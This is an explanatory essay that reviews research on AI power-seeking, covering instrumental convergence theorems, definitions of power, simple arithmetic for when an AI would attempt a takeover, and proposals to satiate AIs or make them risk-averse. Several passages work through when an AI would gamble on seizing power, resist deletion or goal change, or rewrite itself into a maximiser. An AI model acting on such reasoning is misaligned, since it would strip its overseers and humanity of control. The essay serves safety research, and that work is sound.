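*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers how training changes the count of goals that favour gaining power. Training rules out many goals but usually leaves more than one. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that always finds the coin at the end of the level could learn the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar suppose that the agent has a random goal among those that fit its training, and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on.

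A goal that favours shutting down becomes one that favours carrying on if we swap its rewards for shutdown and for some state that the agent could return to repeatedly. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the agent saw neither state in training. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent for nine states.

Krakovna and Kramar list this figure's simplifying assumptions: the agent is patient, rewards are never negative, and the new situation is so unfamiliar that the agent can't reach any training state from it. In their model, shutdown also gives a reward only once, whereas the agent can collect other rewards repeatedly, which biases the comparison towards continuing to run. If developers included shutdown in training, the swap would no longer be guaranteed to produce a goal that fits the training data. The result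 covers situations where the training data give no guidance, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the agent's goal is picked at random.

Turner is now much more sceptical about the original theorems. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about this work, Turner calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The problem is how the post treats reward, which changes a neural network during training but need not be what the finished network is trying to get. Turner recommends the later work with Tadepalli as more realistic on this point.

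### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Thorstad calls the three claims about power described earlier *Goal Realization* (power would help with many goals), *Goal Pursuit* (many agents would pursue it) and *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* (they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity). Only *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* would support the expansion claim, and Thorstad raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems as evidence for it.

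The first is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, rather than disempowering humanity. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, a tendency to avoid shutdown would make it harder to stop, but the tendency does not show that the AI would try. "Power" in these theorems also means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense too.

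The second objection replaces the single shutdown state with an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and it can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of each room. By the second theorem, entering Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions.

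Thorstad argues that this is awkward however one responds. If most agents would go to Dreamland, we could make them safe by building one. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, and so treat them like a single shutdown state, then we can learn little about what agents will do by counting states. The fact that ordinary shutdown is only one state would then be little evidence that agents will avoid it.

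The second response is surely right, and it exposes a weakness in the counting argument, whose result depends on how the modeller divides up the world. One could defend the argument by saying that an AI's goals will probably concern things outside Dreamland, such as factories or scientific results. That is reasonable, but the counting argument was supposed to work without any claim about which goals AIs will have.

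Thorstad's third objection is that we cannot learn from permutations how an agent might easily have turned out. Thorstad gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make crime more likely. The same might be true of an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training.

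This objection works against anyone who treats the count as a probability, but it doesn't show that AIs will have good values. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a related complaint about "designer neutrality". The theorems describe what might happen if nobody used judgement in designing an AI, while we want to know what will happen when designers do. Anyone who thinks that choosing a safe reward function is difficult has to argue for that separately.

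Thorstad also examines a less formal argument, that AIs will be misaligned (have goals we don't want them to have) and will therefore seek to disempower us. Slight misalignment is not enough, since an AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would hardly be dangerous. The argument works only if an AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or values some other goal so highly that achieving more of it outweighs that harm. Researchers have observed misplaced goals in small, simple systems, but Thorstad doubts that these are evidence of anything so extreme.

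### What random desires favour

Gallow tests Bostrom's list of instrumental goals more directly, by drawing the desires of an imaginary superintelligence called Sia at random. Her desires give a number to every possible *world*, a complete course of history including her own actions. Every world has the same expected number, a world's number is as likely to fall a given distance above that expectation as below it, and knowing one world's number doesn't help predict the rest.

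With such desires, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. For example, she is as likely to prefer "make paperclips with the electricity you have" as "seize the power station, then make paperclips". The extra electricity doesn't make her more likely to prefer the second plan, because her desires cover how she gets a result as well as the result itself, and she might dislike seizing things.

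Gallow still finds three tendencies. One is that Sia is more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance. If a plan could end in many different worlds, its expected utility is an average over all of them, and averages are seldom extreme. A predictable plan is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst one available. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, with three options, the chances of Sia choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

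Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that she will soon choose between a and b, and that she could first change her desires so that she would certainly choose a. Changing them leads to one world, while keeping them lets her choose between two others. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best world is one she can reach by keeping her desires.

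Finally, she favours choices that lead to more choices. If she is offered a different prize each day for six days, and the game ends when she takes one, the first prize is her favourite of the six only one time in six, so the other five times she waits.

This last tendency resembles the second theorem of Turner and colleagues, and it is compatible with the claim that any two plans are equally likely to be preferred. Suppose there are a thousand equally predictable plans and 999 begin with waiting. Each plan beats any other half of the time, but the best of the thousand begins with waiting 99.9 per cent of the time. In the comments on the draft of Gallow's paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, one reader objects on these grounds that comparing whole plans misses the point, because what matters is whether most of the best plans share a first step, such as improving technology. Gallow had already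 told this reader that more plans may begin with a power-seeking step, but that those plans also leave more to chance, and that it is hard to know which tendency would be stronger.

The objection is strongest for goals that concern only results, not how they are reached, because better tools then give Sia a better choice of results. Another reader points out that similar worlds should have similar values. Someone who wants paperclips will value a world with 1,001 of them almost exactly as much as one with 1,000. Under Gallow's assumptions the two values are unrelated, and desires like that barely resemble goals. So although Gallow's results follow from the assumptions, they probably understate how much ordinary goals have in common.

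Gallow doubts that Sia's three tendencies would lead her to disempower people, partly because preferring more choices is different from wanting to survive. Suppose that Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices and she has no particular reason to mind dying.

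Sia might have fewer choices in a world without people, because other thinking agents force more decisions on her. An attempt to get rid of us would also leave a lot to chance, because the outcome would depend on how we responded. Her tendency to keep her desires gives her a reason to stop us from altering them, but we might be useful to her in other ways. Even if an action is more likely than each alternative, it can still be unlikely. As Gallow says, someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

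This is a good reply to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but it does less to show that the risk is small. Tarsney says that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Four definitions of power

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea while assuming less about the agent's goals and situation. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of outcomes. At any point, it can still bring about a certain set of *lotteries*, which are lists of the outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power when this set is larger. Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome and rules out only functions that value all outcomes equally. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the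 values of different outcomes are independent.

Convergence then comes in three strengths. It is *weak* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, *strict* if it is more likely to, and *absolute* if it chooses the more powerful position with a probability of 1. Each has to hold for every way of drawing the utility function that meets Tarsney's conditions. How strong the convergence is depends on what "larger" means:

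| Definition | Position A gives more power than position B if ... | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Starting from any lottery in B, A lets the agent shift the probabilities a little in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

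Inclusion gives only strict convergence because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries, in which case it is indifferent between A and B and picks at random. With interiority, whatever the agent wants, it can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so A is always better. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get from B to A.

Relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the results. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up matches the first of these, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2, and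 these preferences are equally likely. The second lottery from going down helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

Several of the goals on Bostrom's list fit these definitions fairly well. A dead agent has only one lottery, which it could usually have had by staying alive and doing nothing. An agent that gets free information can always ignore it, so it loses no lotteries by learning. Money and energy fit less neatly, Tarsney says, because supposing that they help with every possible end is an idealisation. A larger problem is that most real choices involve trade-offs. For example, taking a job in one city rules out taking one in another, and neither inclusion nor interiority can then rank the two options.

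### Choices that no ranking covers

Tarsney proves that no definition of power that ranks every pair of positions could be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent has to choose between two powers. One is the power to *eliminate* any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other is the power to *boost* any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

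An agent that is easy to please, giving three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0, does better by eliminating the bad outcome (expected utility 1) than by boosting a good one (5/6). An agent that is hard to please, giving one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three 0, does better by boosting its favourite (1/2) than by eliminating one of the others (1/3). The answer depends on which kind of agent is more common, and a random draw of utilities that treats all outcomes alike can produce mostly either kind.

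Any ranking of the two kinds of power must put one first or call them equal, and each of these rankings is wrong for some distribution of goals. We can still work out what most agents would do if we know enough about how they get their goals. But that requires knowing something about actual AIs, and we can no longer rely on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

### When near-total control is within reach

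These difficulties largely disappear at the highest degrees of power. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can have its favourite outcome, so no position is better for any final goal, whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Nobody will ever have strictly absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

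Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-total control. In a world of many strong agents, like our own, even the most powerful can't hope to come close to that. Seeking power also carries serious risks and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. So we may not be able to predict much about what an agent will do from the fact that power is useful.

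We can see what this means for a bid to become a singleton with some simple arithmetic. Set the utility of the agent's best outcome at 1. Let q be what it expects if it makes no attempt, f what it expects if an attempt fails, and p its chance of success. It gains by trying if

p + (1 − p)f > q

Shulman's comparison of attack and cooperation has the same form, but it allows victory to have any value. Here victory is worth close to 1 to every agent, because near-total control gives the agent nearly everything it wants. Only q and f still depend on the agent's goals and circumstances. If failure is worth 0, the agent needs a chance of success above q, so an agent that already expects to do well needs better odds than one that does not.

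Suppose, for illustration, that failure is worth 0 and that q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The share of agents that would make the attempt is then p, and the chance that an agent both tries and succeeds is p². A takeover therefore happens 1 per cent of the time if the chance of success is 10 per cent, and 81 per cent of the time if it is 90 per cent.

The motive to become a singleton therefore depends partly on the chance of becoming one. In the six-step version of the expansion claim, the first step (the AI wants more) and the fifth (one system wins) tend to be true or false together. Strong rivals and good security would make an AI less likely to succeed and also less likely to try. An AI far ahead of everyone else would have both the means and the clearest motive. Like Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, it might have shown no sign of that motive earlier.

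A low chance of success is not complete protection, though. An AI that expected people to delete it or change its goals might have a q close to zero. It would then have little to lose and might accept even a poor gamble.

All this assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes. Tarsney allows that an AI might dislike seeking power in itself, strongly enough to outweigh the benefits. If we know nothing about its preferences, it seems just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so its possible preferences might still favour power on balance. But absolute convergence would fail, because we could never be certain that an agent would take a given action if it might strongly dislike actions of that kind.

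### Does one agent's power come at another's expense?

An agent could gain power without taking any from us. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them asked for something else, the others would agree, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and refuse to defer, power has to be at least partly zero-sum, because I can get my way only if you can't stop me. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also seek to disempower others, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand this formally either.

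Each friend in the pizza case has power only as long as the others go along with it, whereas a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, so it would stay in control even if everyone else stopped deferring. An AI that was sure of our cooperation might see no need for that kind of control. But if it thought we might change our minds, it would have a reason to make sure we couldn't stop it, and it could do that only by taking power away from us.

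## Which goals call for everything, and which are satisfied with less?

An agent can want more resources without wanting all of them. Where it stops depends on how much each extra share of the world adds to what it values. Thorstad's *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* requires that agents still gain enough from the later shares to make disempowering people worthwhile.

A paperclip maximiser values resources in proportion to their amount, because twice as much metal makes twice as many paperclips. Other goals have diminishing returns, so each addition is worth less than the one before. If a goal has a ceiling, such as having a million paperclips, paperclips beyond that number add no value. A goal can also cover only a certain place or period, and an agent may follow rules against certain means, such as theft.

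An agent with diminishing returns still gains from taking more resources. If the value it gets is the square root of its share of all resources, going from 99 per cent to 100 per cent raises that value from about 0.995 to 1. The agent would take the last 1 per cent if it could do so safely and without giving anything up. Diminishing returns matter when taking more means giving something up or might fail.

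### A gamble for everything

Suppose an agent securely holds 1 per cent of all resources. It can keep that share or gamble it on an attempt to take everything, which leaves the agent with nothing if the attempt fails. If the agent assigns a value of 1 to having everything, 0 to having nothing and u to keeping its 1 per cent, it gambles when its chance of success is greater than u.

Now suppose the agent has a one-in-ten chance of losing its 1 per cent if it does nothing. If winning would end that danger, the agent gambles when its chance of winning is greater than 0.9 × u.

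| How the agent values resources | Value of 1% | Gambles a secure 1% if success is likelier than | Gambles a 90% secure 1% if success is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.01 | 1% | 0.9% |
| By the square root | 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 1% is enough | 1 | Never | 90% |

An agent might lose what it has to a rival, or because its developer plans to delete it. This risk makes little difference to agents that want more, since they would already gamble on a small chance of success. But it gives the satisfied agent a reason to seek the other 99 per cent, which it would want only to protect what it already has. If it had only a 20 per cent chance of keeping its share, it would gamble on taking the rest whenever the chance of success was above 20 per cent.

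A satisfied agent might not need to control everything to be safe, though. Moving to a server that nobody else controls, or getting a promise it trusts, could protect it just as well as ruling the world and would probably be less likely to fail. The gamble leaves out these options.

A ceiling on a goal also has to be low enough for the AI to be satisfied with less. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines AIs that want up to n copies of a particular genome. Each can have a trillionth of the universe for certain or a 10 per cent chance of all of it. If n is small, a trillionth is enough and the AI takes it. If n is as many copies as the universe can hold, the gamble is worth 100 billion times as much to the AI as the certain share.

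If n is much higher still, the AI might risk everything for a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it vastly more resources. Salamon thinks even this AI could be fairly cautious about ordinary resources, because its ability to do physics experiments would not rise in proportion to how much of the universe it had.

### Limits of place, time and means

Limiting an AI's goal to one place doesn't necessarily stop it from taking resources from elsewhere. An AI that cares only about its factory can still drain a nearby lake, and Bostrom's AI that cares only about its home planet can still use the rest of the cosmos. The lake is safer if the factory's goal has an upper limit that the AI can reach with the water it already has.

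A time limit restricts what an agent can use as well as what it cares about. Carlsmith (2025), in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to hack into other machines and benefit from them. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs that plan over unlimited periods, although some jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years, need fairly long-term planning. Long horizons could also arise by accident, for example if developers try to make an AI harmless and get one that wants to minimise harm even in the distant future.

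Salamon considers an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it would never plan an escape taking several seconds. Such an AI is hard to build reliably. It might hack the clock it used to measure time or, if developers gave it a more robust notion of time, try to invent a time machine.

An AI that follows a rule about means, such as "never steal", gives up whatever it could get only by stealing. If it instead had the goal of minimising theft, it might want to control everyone who could steal. But a rule covers only the means it names, so an AI that never steals land could still try to buy all of it.

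### Can an AI with a limited goal ever finish?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that capping an AI's goal is not enough by itself to limit how much it takes. Suppose developers tell an AI to make a million paperclips and then stop. A reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability" to having failed, since it might have miscounted or its memories might be false. Counting again therefore has a higher expected utility than halting, and the AI keeps counting and builds more and more equipment to help. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about the book, applies the same reasoning to an AI that wants only ten paperclips. Bostrom allows for exceptions if the AI has a special kind of motivation, or if its goal penalises plans with very wide effects on the world.

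The argument works for an AI that cares only whether the paperclips exist. But the gain from recounting them is small and keeps shrinking. If the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded, all further certainty is worth at most 0.001 to it, on a scale where success is worth 1.

Even a tiny penalty for each recount can then make the AI stop. Suppose each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, and the AI's utility function subtracts 0.000001 for each one. The first recount gains 0.0009, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. The fourth would gain 0.0000009, which is less than the penalty, so the AI stops after three. The penalty has to be part of the AI's goal, however. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no reason to stop because its recounts harm people.

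Risk can also outweigh such a small gain. An AI that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has missed its goal has no reason to seize a power station for its counting machines if the attempt has a one-in-a-hundred chance of leading someone to melt down its paperclips. But this risk restrains the AI only while its success can still be undone. If its goal was to have a million paperclips at noon yesterday, a failed attempt today can't change whether it succeeded, and the AI would lose only the chance to check again.

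Discounting does less to stop it. As with Bostrom's space probes, a constant discount rate shrinks later losses and gains equally, so it never makes a recount with no downside a bad idea. It does discourage projects that use resources now but take a long time to produce results. If the AI halves the value of a result for each year of delay, a counting machine that takes ten years to build is worth about a thousandth of what it would be worth if it were ready today.

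On Bostrom's argument, an AI with a limited goal therefore has a reason to keep acting indefinitely, but only a weak reason to take risks. The argument matters most for an AI that can already use whatever it likes without resistance. An AI with rivals and overseers would seldom gain enough from one more recount to justify fighting them.

### Satisficers

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts a result that is good enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong describes one with a target of nine expected paperclips. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten, the expected number is nine, so it is satisfied and does not need to recount them.

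This agent has a target for the *expected* number of paperclips. A reader of the post points out that it would therefore also accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected value of ten. If the ceiling were instead on the goal itself, so that paperclips beyond the ninth were worth nothing, the agent would turn down the gamble and make nine paperclips. But it would then be a maximiser with a limited goal, and Bostrom's recounting argument would apply to it again.

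A satisficer's plan can also be drastic. Taking over the world could produce nine paperclips, and the definition of a satisficer does not specify which acceptable plan the agent picks. Another reader suggests that a satisficer might make modest requests instead, because a takeover would provoke opposition and might fail. That is plausible if the agent chooses the safest acceptable plan, but developers would have to give it that preference.

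Armstrong mainly worries that a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, unless other agents penalise it for being a maximiser. If a satisficer's target is hard to reach and it can easily rewrite its own code, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach that target.

One reader gives an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5. As a maximiser she would turn down the nine and get ten, so she would expect 9, which meets her target.

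Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy before the toss, including turning down the nine. She would then act like a maximiser in this game anyway. But if her goal itself had a ceiling of nine, ten paperclips would be no better than nine, and she would gain nothing by rewriting herself.

Armstrong's exception for agents that face a penalty may also apply often in practice, since developers might well shut down an AI they noticed rewriting itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues more generally that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. For a satisficer, one reason might be that it could no longer control the system it became.

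But a satisficer could cause the same problem without changing itself, by building a separate maximiser to gather resources. That maximiser might keep gathering them after the satisficer had met its goal. Other limits on optimisation have the same weakness. An AI that works towards a target and then switches itself off could leave machines it built still running. Limiting how many plans an AI considers might make it less likely to find a route to power, but would not make it reject one it found.

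### When would seizing power be rational?

Carlsmith sets out the conditions under which an AI would have good reason, by its own lights, to seize power. It has to make plans, act on them consistently, and consider plans that involve seizing power. It also has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for it to gain the power and use it. Its choice then depends on its chance of success and four other things:

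- *Satisfaction* (S) is how good its best option is if it does not seize power.
- *Ambition* (A) is how much it values the power it would gain.
- *Inhibition* (I) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there.
- *Failure aversion* (F) is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

If p is the chance of success, a simplified version of the condition is

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to leave the country and live under a new identity. With illustrative values of 100 for A, 20 for I, 50 for F and 30 for S, stealing is worth 15 to her, which is less than S, so she keeps her job. She would steal if her chance of success were above about 62 per cent. If she disliked lying and stealing more,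 with I at 80, she would not steal even if certain to succeed.

An AI that could easily take over in many different ways hardly needs to worry about failure, and it can probably find a route that its inhibitions don't rule out. Carlsmith says that such an AI needs only to see some advantage in ruling the world over its best alternative. An AI that is completely satisfied and secure would see no such advantage. Bostrom's recounting argument matters more here, because even a tiny gain in certainty could be enough reason to take over if doing so has no drawbacks.

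Carlsmith thinks it's much less clear whether an AI without such an easy path would seize power. Developers can change its options as well as its motives, much as societies prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

### AIs that are cheap to satisfy

Shulman suggested in 2010 that if nobody can make robustly safe AIs, developers might still reduce the danger by building AIs that need few resources to satisfy their demands. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) develops this idea for AIs that want things like a high score. Developers would give an AI what it wanted as long as they did not catch it undermining their control. Suppose this gives the AI 99 per cent of what a successful takeover would, and that it is 95 per cent sure developers will keep their word. It should rebel only if its chance of success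 is above 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent.

Finding out what the AI wants is the hard part. In a test of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two runs, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to a charity, with $5 more for completing the task.

The AI might also have ambitious goals that it does not reveal. Redwood Research warns that if 90 per cent of an AI's motivation came from desires that take few resources to satisfy, and 10 per cent from dangerous ambitions, satisfying those desires could leave the ambitions as its main motivation. The AI would still have a reason to avoid getting caught, because it would then lose its rewards.

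### AIs that would rather bargain

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be averse to risk in resources, so that misaligned ones would prefer a modest payment to a gamble on taking over. As an illustration, they use the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Having $100 is worth about 0.63, having $1,000 is worth 0.99995, and no amount is worth more than 1.

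Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that people have a 51 per cent chance of keeping a promise to pay it x dollars. If it gets nothing when either fails, it cooperates when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

A payment of about $394 is enough, or around ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would want more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the offer. It would also have good reason to doubt an offer that large.

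The AI's risk aversion doesn't have to be set exactly. If it were 10,000 times weaker, a payment of about $3.94 million would be enough, or around $1,000 a day, which could still be a good price for superintelligent work. With too much risk aversion, the AI might take a near-certain chance to steal $10 instead of waiting for a larger but less certain payment.

With this utility function, the AI accepts the same bets whether it has $1 or $1 million, so paying it would not make it more willing to take risks. Thornley and MacAskill also see no obvious reason why the AI would abandon these preferences after thinking about them. The preferences seem strange to us but are consistent, so nobody could exploit the AI by leading it around in circles like Omohundro's driver.

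Bargaining fails, however much people offer, if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than they are to pay. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be that confident. The hope is to make deals with less powerful AIs first, and pay them to reveal misaligned goals or help with safety research. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that this would remove warning shots, because an AI would rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply is that compelling evidence of misalignment from an AI paid to provide it would have a similar effect without the damage. That depends on an AI accepting such a deal before it becomes powerful enough to refuse.

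Risk aversion also makes an AI care intensely about avoiding catastrophes, but such an AI can still prefer cooperation to a takeover that would prevent one. Forethought considers a 20 per cent risk of a catastrophe that a successful takeover would prevent and a payment would let the AI soften. If rebelling again has a 50 per cent chance of success and cooperating a 51 per cent chance of payment, rebelling leaves a 10 per cent chance of the full catastrophe and cooperating leaves a 9.8 per cent chance. The AI cooperates because it cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it.

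The choice of goal still matters for a risk-averse AI. If it cared only about human welfare, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of an outcome worse than extinction. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

Ordinary training may already make AIs somewhat cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. But developers can safely train AIs only on small gambles, so this caution may not extend to a gamble as large as a takeover.

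*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether caution about small gambles carries over to astronomically high stakes. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose a safe "Cooperate" option in 2 per cent of the high-stakes questions. After training on low-stakes examples of risk-averse choices, it did so in about 70 per cent. Two other methods produced rates of 52 and 39 per cent. This is a large improvement, but a model that does not choose the safe option in about three cases out of ten is not a reliable safeguard.

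Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make risk aversion part of a model's general character. They wrote a description of a risk-averse agent and trained four models to behave as they would if given that description. They then changed the format of the test questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". The best versions of two Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the original kind of question.

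On two Gemma models, the direct methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down favourable gambles that it should have accepted under the target utility function. All four models came to prefer more immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended. These tests used hypothetical choices, so they are only indirect evidence of what an AI would do with a real chance to seize power.

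## Will advanced AI be an optimiser of this kind?

The arguments so far assume an agent that ranks outcomes and is willing to make plans involving any part of the world. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that it has to learn to act as an optimiser. Some researchers expect advanced AIs to learn this because inconsistent agents waste resources, and because companies have good reasons to train AIs for long, independent work.

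### How to exploit inconsistent preferences

A trader could profit from someone with circular preferences like those of Omohundro's driver. Arbital's online introduction *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

Suppose this customer has a slice of mushroom pizza. A trader offers pineapple instead for a penny, and the customer accepts. The trader then offers to replace the pineapple with onion, and then the onion with mushroom, both for free, and the customer accepts each time. The customer now has the original slice and one penny less, and the trader can start again. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would have prevented this.

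Inconsistency can waste resources even if nobody takes advantage of it. Suppose a hospital administrator cares only about saving as many lives as possible, but pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Buying the machine would save more lives and leave $900,000 to spare. To avoid such waste, the administrator has to act as if each life had the same price. Arbital notes that this concerns only behaviour, so the administrator need not have a price in mind.

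The mathematics behind this comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
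- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The same goes for any other probabilities.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

According to the coherence argument, other agents could exploit an AI that broke one of these conditions, and a sufficiently advanced AI would not let that happen. In *Summary*, a short account of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, Harris lists three claims that together would let us predict an AI's behaviour in this way: the AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do.

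### Gaps in the ranking

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention exploitation. The link to exploitation comes from *money pumps*, stories like the one about the pizza, which make assumptions about how an agent handles a series of trades. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses money pumps to defend completeness, transitivity and independence, and treats continuity as an exception. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions all assume completeness, and that the one for completeness does not work.

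Suppose you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar piles would make you prefer that pile. But you might still be unable to decide. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out.

The money pump for completeness starts with an agent that has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference against swapping them for the album, so it might make that swap. It also has no preference against then swapping the album for the egg alone, so it might do that too. After both swaps, it would have lost a dollar and gained nothing.

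Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar would then refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can think ahead.

The policy does narrow the agent's later choices. After the first swap, it acts as if it preferred the album to the egg. An agent that had made many such choices might look much like one with a complete ranking. But a different series of offers could have produced a different ranking, so we could not predict what the agent will do just from knowing that nobody can exploit it.

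Bales finds another weak point in the case for continuity. An agent that violates this condition might pay a penny to avoid something terrible, whether the chance of it is 10 per cent or one in a trillion. This may be unwise, but the agent does reduce its risk slightly in return for the penny, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. An AI that considered infinite suffering infinitely bad might behave like this.

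Bales thinks more modest versions of the argument could survive, for example by treating continuity as a simplifying assumption. But he suggests that it may sometimes matter more to find out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to have. A consistent agent can have any goal. Omohundro's driver would be consistent if they simply liked driving, and so would an AI that cared only about following its instructions honestly. Even if the coherence argument works, it shows only that an AI will act as if it has a utility function, not that the function will give any weight to distant places or the far future.

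### Long tasks and paying customers

Competition between developers is a more practical reason to expect optimisers. Bales describes how developers work hard to make their AIs capable, then keep and improve the best ones. This process would probably soon remove an inconsistency that made an AI bad at its job, but it might leave one that never caused any trouble.

Training on long tasks could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer rewards an AI only if software works after several hundred steps. The AI will do better if it remembers what it is trying to achieve, notices when a step has failed and finds ways round obstacles. These habits are useful for almost any task, so training can strengthen them even if nobody gives the AI a dangerous goal. Customers also want these habits, because an AI that needs approval for every step saves less work.

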